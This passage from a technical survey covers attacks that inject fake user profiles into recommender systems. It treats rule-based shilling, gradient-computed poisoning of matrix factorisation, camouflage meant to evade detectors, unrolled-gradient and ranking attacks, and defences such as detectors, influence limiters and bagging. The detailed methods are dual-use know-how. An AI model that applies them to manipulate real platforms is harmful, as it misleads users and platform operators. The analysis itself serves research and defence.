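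The chosen segment was people who had given four or five stars to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. Fake users gave the highest rating to these horror films and to the target. When fake profiles made up 1% of the total, the target appeared in the segment's recommendations far more often than it did under an average attack. The effect on other users was smaller, which matters little to an attacker who wants to sell a horror film. A second segment, built around Harrison Ford's films, gave similar results.

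These were all simulated attacks on real ratings. After a long-standing MovieLens user became convinced that people were shilling new films, Lam and Riedl looked for evidence of this and found none. Seminario noted in a later thesis that researchers had relied on attack models developed in the laboratory because nobody had studied attacks "in the wild". The experiments therefore show how vulnerable the algorithms are, but not how often anyone exploits the weakness or which profiles real attackers use.

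### Detecting fake profiles

Fake profiles written by the same rule tend to look alike. In an average attack, a hundred profiles all give the target the same extreme rating and give other films ratings scattered around each film's average. The profiles may also contain implausibly many ratings, since no real person has seen every film.

Early detectors looked for these regularities. DegSim measures a profile's average similarity to its nearest neighbours, which tends to be unusually high for profiles built to resemble many people. *Finding Group Shilling in Recommendation System* (Su, Zeng and Chen, 2005) searched for groups of suspiciously similar accounts. *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, 2006) trained a classifier to separate fake profiles from real ones, using both general measures and measures tailored to particular rules.

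Detectors of this kind sometimes mistake real users with unusual tastes for fake ones, and those users are among the people collaborative filtering serves best. The detectors also look for profiles that follow known rules, and an attacker can build profiles differently. Williams argued that the known profiles work well because researchers designed them around the algorithms, so an attacker who departs from them will need more accounts, and a large burst of new accounts is easier to spot. The argument is reasonable, but it fails if some other profile is equally effective and looks more ordinary.

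### Early bounds on manipulation

Other researchers tried to limit the damage without identifying the attackers. Resnick and Sami's influence limiter, first published in 2007, bases each account's influence on how much its past ratings have improved predictions. When an account rates an item, the system records how much that rating changes the prediction for a given user, say Alice. If Alice later rates the item, the system can tell whether the change made the prediction better or worse. It then restricts the account's influence on the next item so that the harm the account could do never exceeds the good it has done so far plus a small allowance, c/n. An attacker with n fake accounts can therefore do at most c in total net damage. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, for example, a new account starts with an allowance of 0.001.

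This guarantee holds no matter how few raters are honest, but it covers only net damage. An account that has helped Alice with many films may still mislead her about one. The guarantee also covers only the immediate change in a prediction, but a fake rating can also distort later predictions. Resnick and Sami regard this as a serious gap, because an attacker can easily anticipate such effects when the algorithm is well known.

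The protection also disadvantages honest newcomers, because the system largely ignores them until they have proved useful. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c), and that any system with the same guarantee must lose about that much in the worst case. Therefore, no useful recommender can offer this guarantee against an unlimited number of fake accounts.

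Van Roy and Yan instead asked which algorithms resist manipulation by themselves. Their main result concerns algorithms they call linear, which predict a probability for every possible set of ratings. If a fraction r of the profiles is fake, a linear algorithm's prediction is a weighted average:

P(x) = (1 − r)P_honest(x) + rP_fake(x)

P(x) is therefore never less than (1 − r)P_honest(x), whatever the attacker does. The fake data can reduce the probability of an honest user's whole series of ratings by a factor of at most 1/(1 − r). Taking logarithms and averaging over the n items the user has rated gives the bound:

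distortion ≤ (1/n) ln(1/(1 − r))

Distortion here is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the predictions with and without the fake data. As Alice rates more films, her ratings fit the honest part of the data better than the fake part, so the fake part has less influence on her predictions. Suppose that 10% of the profiles are fake and that a site would otherwise predict likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time. Van Roy and Yan calculate that the site can keep its accuracy at 75% or more by asking each user to rate 21 items first.

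The bound holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm and all the honest data. However, it assumes that the honest user behaves as the algorithm would predict from clean data, and it limits only the average distortion, whereas shilling usually targets a single item. With 10% fake profiles, the bound would allow the whole distortion to fall on one film and move its predicted rating by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.9 stars on a five-star scale. Van Roy and Yan acknowledge that they offer no guarantee for individual products.

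They also constructed a case in which a user-based neighbourhood method never recovers, however many items a user rates. The attacker matches each honest profile with a fake one that agrees with it on everything the honest user rated, so half the profiles are fake and a fixed share of the user's neighbours is always fake. In tests on Netflix ratings, with 4,000 honest users and between 444 and 4,000 fake ones, predictions from a neighbourhood method moved much more than those from a linear method once users had rated many films. The linear method was also slightly more accurate for these users.

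### Why rules were not enough

Williams says that researchers found the rules by reverse-engineering recommendation algorithms, but a finished rule stays the same whatever algorithm the victim uses. When Lam and Riedl used the same 100 average profiles against an item-based method instead of a user-based one, the attack lost almost two-thirds of its effect on predicted ratings. Williams also reports that systems which fit a model to the ratings, or combine several kinds of data, reduced these attacks to "mere annoyances" for the most part. Such systems may be safer, or it may be that nobody had yet designed an attack for them. Item-based methods had also seemed safe until Mobasher and colleagues worked out a new profile by hand, which is harder to do when a model fits thousands of parameters jointly.

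A rule that achieves one goal may also fail at another. Lam and Riedl found that random profiles written to lower a film's rating slightly raised it under their item-based method, and they were unsure why. In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005) considered an author who wants to promote her own book and suppress its rivals in the same genre. Giving her book the top rating and the rivals the lowest would not work against a user-based method, because the readers she wants to reach like some of those rivals, so her fake users would no longer resemble those readers. Attacking each rival separately would take more effort and might not reach the right readers. An attacker who writes ratings by rule needs a new design for each new goal of this kind. One who computes the ratings, as Li and colleagues did for matrix factorisation in 2016, can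 instead change the function to be maximised.

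## Matrix factorisation: fake users computed by optimisation

Matrix factorisation fits a single model to the whole table of ratings, whereas neighbourhood methods compare one user or item with another. Alternating minimisation, one way of fitting the model, was a major component of the winning entry in the Netflix Challenge, a public contest to improve the company's predicted ratings (Jain, Netrapalli and Sanghavi, *Low-rank Matrix Completion using Alternating Minimization*, 2012). Li and colleagues computed fake users to attack alternating minimisation and nuclear norm minimisation. Both attacks use gradient ascent, as the attack on support vector machines did.

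### Filling in the table of ratings

A film site's table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each film, is almost entirely empty. The MovieLens data that Li and colleagues used hold 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users, which fill about 0.5% of the cells. Matrix completion is the task of estimating the missing ratings.

Predicting unknown ratings requires some pattern in the known ones, so matrix factorisation assumes that a few factors explain most of people's tastes. Each user i has a list of k numbers, uᵢ, and each film j has a list of the same length, vⱼ. The predicted rating is the dot product uᵢ·vⱼ. With two factors, a user with the list (1, −0.5) and a film with the list (2, 1) give a prediction of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The factors have no preset meanings, and training finds numbers that fit the known ratings.

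A table built this way has rank at most k, and an m × n table of rank k has k(m + n − k) degrees of freedom. With ten factors, the MovieLens table therefore depends on about 1.65 million numbers instead of 3.7 billion, and the site has about twelve known ratings per number.

Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, proved that for most n × n tables of low rank r, a small sample of known cells, a constant times n^1.2 · r · log n, determines all the others exactly. The theorem assumes that the known cells are a random sample and that their values are true. An attacker who opens accounts chooses which cells to fill and with what values, so the guarantee no longer applies.

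### Two ways to fit the model

Alternating minimisation looks for the lists that minimise

Σ (Mᵢⱼ − uᵢ·vⱼ)² + λ_U Σ ‖uᵢ‖² + λ_V Σ ‖vⱼ‖²

where M holds the ratings, the first sum runs over the known ones, and the penalties keep the numbers small. The problem is not convex when both sets of lists can change. But if the films' lists stay fixed, finding each user's list is an ordinary ridge regression, with the user's ratings as labels and the films' lists as features. The algorithm solves these regressions for all the users, then fixes the users' lists and does the same for the films, and repeats. Jain and colleagues gave the first proof that this recovers the true table, under conditions similar to those of Candès and Recht. Their proof also requires a good starting point.

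Nuclear norm minimisation searches over whole tables instead of lists. Ideally it would find the table of lowest rank that fits the ratings, but that problem is NP-hard. Any table is a sum of rank-one tables, each with a weight called a singular value, and the rank is the number of weights that are not zero. The nuclear norm replaces this count with the sum of the weights, which is a convex function. The recommender then minimises

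Σ (Mᵢⱼ − Xᵢⱼ)² + 2λ‖X‖\*

over all tables X, where ‖X‖\* is the nuclear norm. Hastie, Mazumder and colleagues (2014), in *Matrix Completion and Low-Rank SVD via Fast Alternating Least Squares*, describe a simple way to solve it. The algorithm fills the empty cells with its current guesses, computes the singular values, subtracts λ from each, sets any that become negative to zero, and repeats. With λ = 1, singular values of 5, 2 and 0.5 become 4, 1 and 0, so the rank drops from three to two.

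With matching penalties and enough factors, the two problems have the same best predictions. Hastie and colleagues derive this from the fact that a table's nuclear norm equals half the smallest possible sum of squared entries in two sets of lists that produce the table. However, the two problems require very different amounts of computation. Panish and Villani (2025), in *Matrix Completion*, found their nuclear norm solvers too slow for a MovieLens table of only 943 users and 1,682 films, while alternating minimisation handled it easily.

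### What the attacker maximises

In symbols, the budget limits the fake users to a share α of the real ones, the items each may rate to B, and every rating to the range from −Λ to Λ. Within this budget the attacker maximises a function R of the predictions for real users. If M̄ is the table of predictions without the attack and M̂ the table with it, then:

- the availability goal is R_av = Σ (M̂ᵢⱼ − M̄ᵢⱼ)², summed over the cells that users have not rated
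- the integrity goal is R_in = Σ wⱼM̂ᵢⱼ, summed over all real users and the items the attacker has picked, with a weight wⱼ for each item
- the hybrid goal is μ₁R_av + μ₂R_in.

R_av measures how far the predictions move, whether or not they become less accurate, so an attack that corrects a poor clean prediction still counts as a success. In practice, most large changes to a reasonably accurate recommender will make its predictions worse.

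The signs of μ₁ and μ₂ let one formula cover quite different attackers:

| μ₁ | μ₂ | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | To change predictions as much as possible |
| 1 | −1 | To change predictions in general and lower the target's ratings |
| 0 | 1 | To raise the target's ratings, whatever happens to other items |
| −1 | 1 | To raise the target's ratings and change other predictions little |

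Li and colleagues call the last of these leaving a "light trace". The negative weight penalises every change in a prediction, including changes to the target's predictions. In their experiments the target's weight was 2, so raising its prediction by Δ for one user adds 2Δ to the attacker's objective and subtracts Δ². The net gain is therefore largest at Δ = 1, even if no other prediction changes. A smaller penalty, or one that left out the target, would allow a larger increase.

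### The gradient for alternating minimisation

Choosing which B items each fake user should rate is a hard combinatorial problem, and Li and colleagues avoid it by picking the items at random. Only the values of the ratings remain to be optimised, which they do by projected gradient ascent:

1. Give each fake user B random items and random ratings.
2. Train the recommender on the real and fake ratings together.
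3. Compute the gradient of R with respect to every fake rating.
4. Move the ratings a step along the gradient, and cut off any that pass −Λ or Λ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the ratings settle.

The random start also lets the availability attack begin, because the derivative of R_av with respect to a prediction, 2(M̂ᵢⱼ − M̄ᵢⱼ), is zero everywhere until the fake users have changed some predictions.

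Step 3 uses the implicit gradient, the method Biggio and colleagues introduced for support vector machines. At the training optimum, the list for film j satisfies

λ_V vⱼ = Σ (rᵢⱼ − uᵢ·vⱼ) uᵢ

where rᵢⱼ is user i's rating and the sum runs over everyone who rated the film, real or fake. Moving all the terms in vⱼ to the left gives

(λ_V I + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ) vⱼ = Σ rᵢⱼuᵢ.

The matrix on the left contains no ratings. If the users' lists stay fixed, vⱼ is therefore a linear function of each rating, and its derivative with respect to the rating by a fake user f is

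∂vⱼ/∂r_fj = (λ_V I + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ)⁻¹ u_f.

The dot product of this with a real user's list tells the attacker how much that user's prediction for film j will change. Multiplying each such change by the derivative of R with respect to the prediction, and adding up over the real users, completes the gradient. (In the paper, the penalties in the training objective have an extra factor of 2 that is missing from the optimality conditions. The formulas here follow the conditions, and the difference only rescales λ.)

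This derivative leaves out much of what happens in training. It holds every user's list fixed, including the fake user's, while the film's list responds. Li and colleagues set the derivatives of the real users' lists to zero. They compute how a fake user's list responds with the films' lists held fixed, but R depends only on the predictions for real users, so that response contributes nothing to the derivative of R.

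The shortcut needs only a k × k system for each film, whereas with ten factors the full Hessian for the MovieLens data would have 1.65 million rows. The full Hessian is also not invertible when there are two or more factors. Applying the same rotation to all the users' and films' lists changes neither the predictions nor the penalties, so the optimum is not a single point. Holding the users' lists fixed removes this freedom, and the penalty then guarantees that each of the small matrices has an inverse.

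The drawback is that a fake rating of one film appears to have no effect on any other film, so an attacker who wants to promote a film gets no guidance on how the fake users should rate the rest. Later researchers tried to correct this weakness.

### One fake rating, worked through

Suppose there is only one factor, so each list is a single number. Three real users, each with the factor 1, have rated a film −1 on a scale from −2 to 2, and λ_V = 1. The film's factor is then

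v = (−1 − 1 − 1)/(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = −0.75

and the predicted rating for each real user is also −0.75. It is a little above −1 because the penalty pulls the factor towards zero.

A fake user whose factor is also 1 now gives the film a rating r. The film's factor becomes v = (r − 3)/5. Its derivative with respect to r is 0.2 for every value of r, so gradient ascent increases the rating to the maximum, r = 2, and the factor rises to −0.2. A second identical fake user would raise the factor to about 0.17, and the recommender would then predict that the real users will like the film slightly.

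The attack is much weaker against a popular film. If 300 real users had rated it −1, one fake rating of 2 would move the factor only from −0.997 to −0.987. Lam and Riedl had also found that films with few ratings gained the most from average profiles.

The calculation depends on the fake user's factor staying at 1, but training would normally change it. Suppose the fake user has rated nothing else, λ_U is also 1, and the real users' factors stay at 1. Training then settles on a factor of −1 for both the fake user and the film, because opposite tastes best explain a high rating for a film that everyone else dislikes. The prediction for the real users falls from −0.75 to −1, so the attack harms the film it was meant to promote.

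To keep a factor near 1, the fake user must agree with the real users about other films. The fake user in the neighbourhood example had to resemble Alice for much the same reason.

### The gradient for the nuclear norm

The nuclear norm has no derivative at tables where some singular values are zero, which includes every low-rank trained table. LASSO's penalty also has no derivative at zero, where every slope between −1 and 1 gives a line that touches the graph without crossing it. The set of these slopes is called the subdifferential. At an optimum, it must contain the slope that balances the rest of the objective.

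For a table X = UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ holds the nonzero singular values, the subdifferential of the nuclear norm is the set of tables UVᵀ + W. Here W is any table with UᵀW = 0, WV = 0 and largest singular value at most 1. X is optimal when the error on the known ratings, with zeros in the other cells, equals λ(UVᵀ + W) for some such W.

In the earlier example with singular values of 5, 2 and 0.5, if every cell is known and λ = 1, the first two parts of the table each lose exactly 1. The term λUVᵀ accounts for these losses. The third part loses only 0.5, its whole value, and W accounts for that loss.

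For each rating, the condition becomes

Mᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ(Σ + λI)vⱼ + λwᵢⱼ

where uᵢ and vⱼ are now rows of U and V. Li and colleagues differentiate this in pieces, as before. To find how a fake user's row responds, they hold V, Σ and W fixed and treat the B ratings as B equations for the unknown numbers in the row. If there are fewer equations than unknowns, many rows satisfy them all. If there are more, there may be no exact solution. They therefore look for the row that minimises the squared error in the equations plus a small multiple τ of its squared length. This is a ridge regression, and it always has exactly one solution. If A is the matrix of the equations' coefficients, the derivative with respect to the rating of film j is approximately

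(AᵀA + τI)⁻¹(Σ + λI)vⱼ.

A similar formula gives the response of the film's row.

Their formula for the singular values is harder to defend. They hold everything else in a single rating's equation fixed and solve for σₖ, which gives a derivative of 1/(u_fk·v_jk). But every rating in the table helps determine σₖ. If all the cells are known, the correct derivative is the product u_fk·v_jk, not its reciprocal. When u_fk and v_jk are both 0.1, the formula gives 100 and the true value is 0.01. The sign is right, but the formula gives the most weight to the cells that affect the singular value least. The correct derivative may therefore have made the nuclear norm attack stronger.

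### Fake users who look ordinary

Fake users who rate films at random are easy to notice because real users mostly rate popular films. Li and colleagues wanted fake users who resembled real ones but still did damage, and they described this compromise as a probability distribution over fake ratings.

The distribution has two parts. The prior describes normal behaviour: each fake rating of film j follows a normal distribution with the mean ξⱼ and the variance σⱼ² of the real users' ratings of that film. The second part, which they call the likelihood, is proportional to exp(βR), so it favours ratings that do more for the attacker. Multiplying the two gives a posterior distribution proportional to

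exp(−Σ (r_fj − ξⱼ)²/2σⱼ² + βR).

When the constant β is 0, the fake users only imitate real ones, and as β grows they increasingly serve the attack. The likelihood here is defined to be higher when the attack does more damage, whereas in ordinary statistics it would model how the data arose.

Suppose real ratings of a film have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and each extra point in a fake rating adds 0.6 to R (as it would in the worked example if R were the sum of the three real users' predictions). The fake rating then follows a normal distribution with mean −1 + 0.6β and standard deviation 1. With β = 1 the mean is −0.4, which looks like an ordinary rating, and with β = 5 it is 2, the top of the scale.

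The attacker cannot sample from the full posterior directly, because R depends on the fake ratings through the whole training process. Li and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a method that follows the gradient of the log probability and adds random noise at every step:

new ratings = old ratings + (s/2)(pull towards the film's mean + β∇R) + noise

The pull on each rating is (ξⱼ − r_fj)/σⱼ², s is the step size, and the noise has variance s. The noise keeps the ratings moving, mostly among values where the posterior is high, instead of letting them settle at a peak. As a result, the fake users differ from one another as real people do. The attacker still has to retrain the recommender at every step.

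The sampler rates every film for every fake user. To meet the budget, the attacker then keeps only the B ratings furthest from zero and limits them to between −Λ and Λ. Keeping the most extreme ratings partly undoes the camouflage, but it may also help, depending on how the attacker computes each film's mean rating. The paper's formula divides each film's total by the number of all users, which suggests that missing ratings count as zero. Films that few people have rated would then have means near zero, and the fake users would mostly keep ratings of popular films.

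### Results on film ratings

Li and colleagues used the full MovieLens collection for alternating minimisation, keeping only users who had rated at least 20 films and rescaling ratings to run from −2 to 2. They used only 1,000 users and 1,700 films for the nuclear norm, to limit computation. The target was a randomly chosen film with an average predicted rating of about 0.8. They compared plain gradient ascent and the camouflaged attack with a uniform attack, in which fake users give random ratings to random films.

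Most of the results are in graphs, so the effect sizes given here are approximate. When the attacker wanted only to lower the target's rating, the average prediction fell from 0.8 to about −0.3, a drop of more than a quarter of the whole scale. When the attacker also wanted to leave little trace, it fell to about −0.1. That drop of 0.9 is just under the limit of 1 that the penalty implies, so the restraint weakened the attack only slightly. The nuclear norm results were similar.

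For availability, plain ascent moved the predictions furthest, the camouflaged attack moved them slightly less, and the uniform attack moved them least. At realistic budgets, though, the margin over the uniform attack was small. One of the conference's published reviews of Li and colleagues' paper said the graphs showed little difference from random fake users until these made up 10% or even 15% of profiles, which is roughly 14,000 to 21,000 accounts on a site with 138,000 users. The reviewer doubted that the gain justified the extra computation and sophistication.

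The same reviewer called the uniform attack a strawman, particularly for promoting or demoting one film. This criticism is fair, because a fake user who rates 25 random films out of 27,000 has less than one chance in a thousand of rating the target. The average and bandwagon profiles of the previous decade always rate it, but Li and colleagues did not compare their attack with either. Their experiments therefore do not show that computed ratings work better than well-designed rules. Other reviewers noted that the experiments used a single dataset and asked how many times they had been repeated.

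A later test gives better evidence that a small number of fake users can promote an item. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) tested both attacks against matrix factorisation on Amazon music ratings and Yelp business ratings. Every fake user gave the target item a high rating and rated up to 20 other items. On the music data, the target appeared in the top ten recommendations of 0.17% of real users without an attack. When fake users equalled 1% of the real ones, the plain attack raised this to 18% and the camouflaged attack to 20%. On Yelp, both attacks raised it from 0.15% to about 41%.

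These numbers are partly due to how few ratings most items had. The average music item had fewer than six, and 1% of the users meant 88 fake accounts, so a typical target had about fifteen fake ratings for every real one. The worked example suggests that the same accounts would have far less influence on an item with thousands of ratings.

### Did the camouflage work?

Li and colleagues used a paired t-test to judge how well the fake users were hidden. The test checks whether the average difference between paired measurements is further from zero than chance would explain, and they applied it to the items that real and fake users had rated. For plain ascent the p-value was below 0.05, so the test detected the fake users. For the camouflaged attack with β = 0.6 it was about 0.7, and they concluded that these users were hard to distinguish from normal ones. In an experiment with B = 25, larger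 β did more damage but lowered the p-value.

A p-value of 0.7 means that, if the groups were alike, a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 70% of the time. It does not mean that the fake users are probably genuine. A test can also miss a real difference because the sample is small or because the test measures the wrong thing.

A paired t-test measures only an average, so large differences in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose an operator compares the share of real and fake users who rated each of four films:

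| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Fake users | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Difference | 30 | 10 | −10 | −30 |

The fake users have reversed the order of popularity, but the average difference is zero, so the test detects no change. It would also miss a group of accounts that are suspiciously similar to one another, which detectors such as DegSim already checked for. Li and colleagues chose β = 0.6 partly because the p-value had settled near 0.7 there. In effect, they tuned the attack to pass this test, and a defender could use a different one.

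Fang and colleagues did use another. They computed six statistics for each user, such as how far the ratings depart from each item's average, and trained a support vector machine to separate real users from fake ones. The table gives the percentage of real users on the music data who saw the target in their top ten, before and after the site removed every account that the classifier flagged:

| Fake users, as a share of real ones | Plain, before | Plain, after | Camouflaged, before | Camouflaged, after |
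|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.5 | 0.4 | 10.2 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 18.0 | 3.1 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| 3% | 36.8 | 22.8 | 35.9 | 26.3 |
| 5% | 57.0 | 32.4 | 57.3 | 35.2 |

The camouflage helped, because the classifier missed more of the camouflaged users than of the plain ones. But it still detected enough of them that, at 1%, removing the flagged accounts cut the attack's effect by more than half. The test favoured the defender in one respect, since the classifier had trained on 800 fake users produced by the same attack. An operator facing a new attack would have no such examples. Even with this training, the classifier missed enough fake users at the larger budgets that the target was still recommended to a quarter to a third of real users.

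### The defences Li and colleagues suggest

Li and colleagues suggest two defences but test neither. One is to watch for changes in accuracy and in the correlations between ratings, since ratings computed to serve an attacker may not correlate as real ones do. The classifier's partial success supports looking at patterns of ratings. Watching overall accuracy is less promising when an attacker promotes a single item, because such attacks barely change the average error, and the light-trace goal reduces the change further.

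The other idea is to combine several models, for instance by bagging, which trains each model on a random sample of the data and averages their predictions. This should help when fake users are so rare that most samples contain none. If a site has ten fake users among 100,000 and each model trains on 1,000 users, about 90% of the models will train on no fake users. If the site has 1,000 fake users, nearly every sample will contain some, with an average of about ten. Each model then trains on roughly the same proportion of poison as the full dataset contains, and averaging does little to remove an error that all the models share.

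## Recommender attacks since 2016: better gradients, rankings and unknown models

Li and colleagues used an approximate gradient, tried to change predicted ratings instead of the recommendation lists that users see, and assumed that the attacker knew the victim's algorithm. Later researchers have worked on all three limitations. They usually measure success by the hit rate, the percentage of real users whose top 10, 20 or 50 recommendations include the target item.

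### Did the 2016 attack ignore retraining?

Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, argued that earlier optimised attacks had computed the wrong gradient. Fake data can affect the attacker's loss directly, if the recommender takes them as an input when it makes a prediction. They can also affect it indirectly, through the parameters that the recommender learns. If X̂ is the fake data, θ\* the trained parameters and A the attacker's loss, then:

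∇A = ∂A/∂X̂ + (∂A/∂θ\*)(∂θ\*/∂X̂)

Tang and colleagues wrote that four earlier papers, including the 2016 factorisation attack paper, had "completely ignored" the second term. Ignoring it amounts to assuming that the fake data have no effect on training.

Taken literally, the charge is wrong about the 2016 attack, because the films' factor lists are trained parameters and Li and colleagues do differentiate them with respect to the fake ratings. Later in their paper, Tang and colleagues describe the method more accurately. They count this derivative as part of the direct term, because alternating minimisation gives each film's list as a formula in the ratings and the users' lists. The 2016 attack leaves out how the users' lists respond to the fake ratings, and so misses any effect that a fake rating of one film has on another.

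This omission can matter a great deal. In the earlier one-factor example, three real users with the factor 1 had rated a film −1, and a fake user rated it 2. Suppose the fake user also rates a popular film, whose factor stays at 1 whatever a single account does, and that training now chooses the fake user's factor:

| Fake user's rating of the popular film | Fake user's factor | Real users' predicted rating of the target |
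|---|---|---|
| No fake user | – | −0.75 |
| 1 | −0.27 | −0.87 |
| 2 | 0.44 | −0.51 |

The attack backfires if the fake user rates the popular film 1, but it works if the rating is 2, because the fake user then resembles the real ones. The 2016 formula gives a derivative of zero for this rating, so an attacker who wanted only to promote the target would never change it. Tang and colleagues therefore overstated their criticism, but they were right that the gradient missed something important.

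### Differentiating through the training run

Tang and colleagues recover the missing derivatives by unrolling, which means treating training as a long chain of calculations and applying the chain rule to every step. A step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − α∇θL, where α is the step size. If S is the derivative of the current parameters with respect to the fake data, the same step gives:

new S = (I − αH)S − αM

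H and M are the second derivatives in the implicit gradient, −H⁻¹M, which S approaches when training converges. In the least-squares example, H was 6, M was 2.333 and the implicit gradient was −0.389. If training starts from the trained slope with α = 0.1, S is −0.233 after one step, −0.327 after two and −0.364 after three.

Unrolling works even if training does not reach an exact optimum or H has no inverse. This suits matrix factorisation, where H usually has no inverse. However, the attacker needs enough memory to store the parameters from every training step, and the gradient is exact only for the training run that the attacker simulates.

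Tang and colleagues worked with implicit feedback, which records only whether a user has clicked on, bought or visited an item. Each entry in a fake profile is therefore 0 or 1, so the attacker has to round the computed values after every update. Their surrogate was weighted matrix factorisation, which fits both the zeros and the ones but gives the zeros less weight.

They also proposed two approximations that need less computation. One is to unroll only the last few training steps. They tested this on artificial data with 900 normal users, 100 fake users and 300 items, using a surrogate trained for 100 steps. Unrolling every step gave the target a top-ten hit rate of 56.8%, while unrolling only the last five gave 36.8%. Dropping the earlier steps makes the gradient too small. It also changes the gradient's direction, because some combinations of parameters converge more slowly than others.

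The other approximation is to choose a surrogate that takes the fake data as an input, so that the direct term is not zero. Tang and colleagues used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each item's column of clicks into a few numbers and reconstructs it. Using the direct term alone takes almost no extra computation, but it gave a weaker attack than unrolling many steps. Unrolling all 100 steps was not the best choice either. Tang and colleagues suggest that a slightly inaccurate gradient may help the search escape a poor local optimum.

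A later comparison by other researchers supports the case for unrolling. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran both attacks on a MovieLens dataset of 6,014 users, with fake users equal to 1% of the real ones. They counted a hit when at least one of five target films appeared in a user's top 20. Against weighted matrix factorisation, the hit rate was 6.1% without an attack, 6.7% under the 2016 attack and 7.4% under Tang and colleagues' attack. The newer attack roughly doubled the gain, from 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, but these differences are small given standard deviations of between 0.2 and 0.5 points across ten runs.

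### From predicted ratings to recommendation lists

If a user's tenth-best film has a predicted rating of 4.2, raising the target from 3.0 to 4.0 achieves nothing, but raising it from 4.1 to 4.3 puts it in the top ten. Fang and colleagues therefore designed an attack on the lists themselves. Their attacker minimises:

Σ g(p(u, i) − p(u, t)), where g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x/b))

Here p is a predicted rating, t is the target, and the sum runs over users u and the items i in each user's top N. Each term is close to 1 while item i outranks the target and close to 0 once the target overtakes it. They set b to 0.01, which makes this change very abrupt. The slope of g is about 0.66 when the target is 0.05 points behind, but practically zero when it is half a point behind. The gradient therefore comes mostly from users whose top-N lists the target has almost entered.

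Fang and colleagues also used influence functions, which estimate how much a prediction would change if one training example were missing. The calculation is a version of the implicit gradient that varies an example's weight instead of its contents. They added up the estimated effects of each real user's ratings on the predictions for the target, chose the 400 users with the largest totals, and optimised the fake users to promote the target to them.

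The table shows the percentage of all real users who saw the target in their top ten when fake users equalled 0.5% of the real ones, which meant about 44 fake accounts on the Amazon music data and 58 on Yelp.

| Attack | Music | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Plain 2016 attack | 9.5 | 16.2 |
| List-based, 400 random users | 9.4 | 16.5 |
| List-based, all users | 13.6 | 23.0 |
| List-based, 400 influential users | 15.2 | 22.6 |

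The list-based attack did clearly better than the 2016 attack at this budget, but choosing influential users added little. On Yelp, optimising for all users worked slightly better. Selecting users may mainly help by reducing computation, since optimising for 400 selected users worked about as well as optimising for all 11,534. The advantage over the 2016 attack also shrank as the budget grew. With 5% fake users, the hit rates on the music data were 60% for the list-based attack and 57% for the 2016 attack.

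The finished fake users are similar to the average profiles of 2004. After the optimisation, the attacker keeps the 20 items with the highest computed ratings, discards those ratings, and draws new ones at random around each item's mean. The optimisation therefore only chooses which items to rate, which the plain 2016 attack did at random. The gradient used for this choice has the gap that Tang and colleagues identified, so it ignores how a rating could make the fake user resemble real ones.

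Attacks on user-based neighbourhood methods explicitly aim for that resemblance. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, minimised a loss with one term that moves the fake user into real users' sets of nearest neighbours and another that moves the target item onto those users' recommendation lists. They also compared their computed profiles with rule-based ones, which the 2016 paper had not done. On FilmTrust, a film site with 1,508 users, adding 1% fake users with computed profiles raised the hit rate in the top 20 from 0.6% to 8.8%, whereas random and average profiles left it below 1%. On a denser MovieLens dataset, the computed profiles reached only 2.0%, and the average profiles had no effect.

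Average profiles had worked much better for Lam and Riedl, probably because each of their fake users rated every film. Chen and colleagues' fake users each rated only about as many films as a typical real user. Chen and colleagues also found that all the attacks were less effective against recommenders that measured similarity by the Euclidean distance between users' ratings. Their explanation is that a fake user can match the direction of a real user's ratings more easily than it can get close to the ratings themselves.

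Fang, Yang and colleagues attacked graph-based recommenders in 2018. These systems treat ratings as links between users and items, follow links at random from a given user, occasionally return to that user, and recommend the items they reach most often. When Fang and colleagues retested that attack in 2020, 1% fake users raised the hit rate on Yelp from 0.2% to 26.6%. Focusing on influential users raised it only to 27.0%.

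### Attacking an unknown model

An outsider can often collect ratings from public pages but seldom knows which algorithm a site uses. Tang and colleagues tested an attack under these conditions, using check-ins by 13,100 users at 14,000 venues on the social network Gowalla. The attacker used a matrix factorisation model as a surrogate to compute 131 fake users, 1% of the real number, and unrolled only the last 10% of the training steps. The table gives the percentage of users who saw at least one of five target venues in their top 50 recommendations. The popular targets came from the most visited 5% of venues and the obscure ones from the least visited half.

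| Victim | Popular, before | Popular, after | Obscure, before | Obscure, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 10.1 | 14.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| NCF, a neural network | 11.8 | 12.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Mult-VAE, an autoencoder | 9.6 | 16.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Item-based neighbourhood | 15.0 | 25.5 | 0.7 | 1.9 |

The poison transferred to every victim model, but unevenly. It barely promoted popular venues on NCF, and its largest gain was against the neighbourhood method, the model least like the surrogate. Poison computed with the 2016 shortcut usually transferred much less well. However, the surrogate used with the shortcut also had a different training algorithm, so the gradient may not explain the whole difference.

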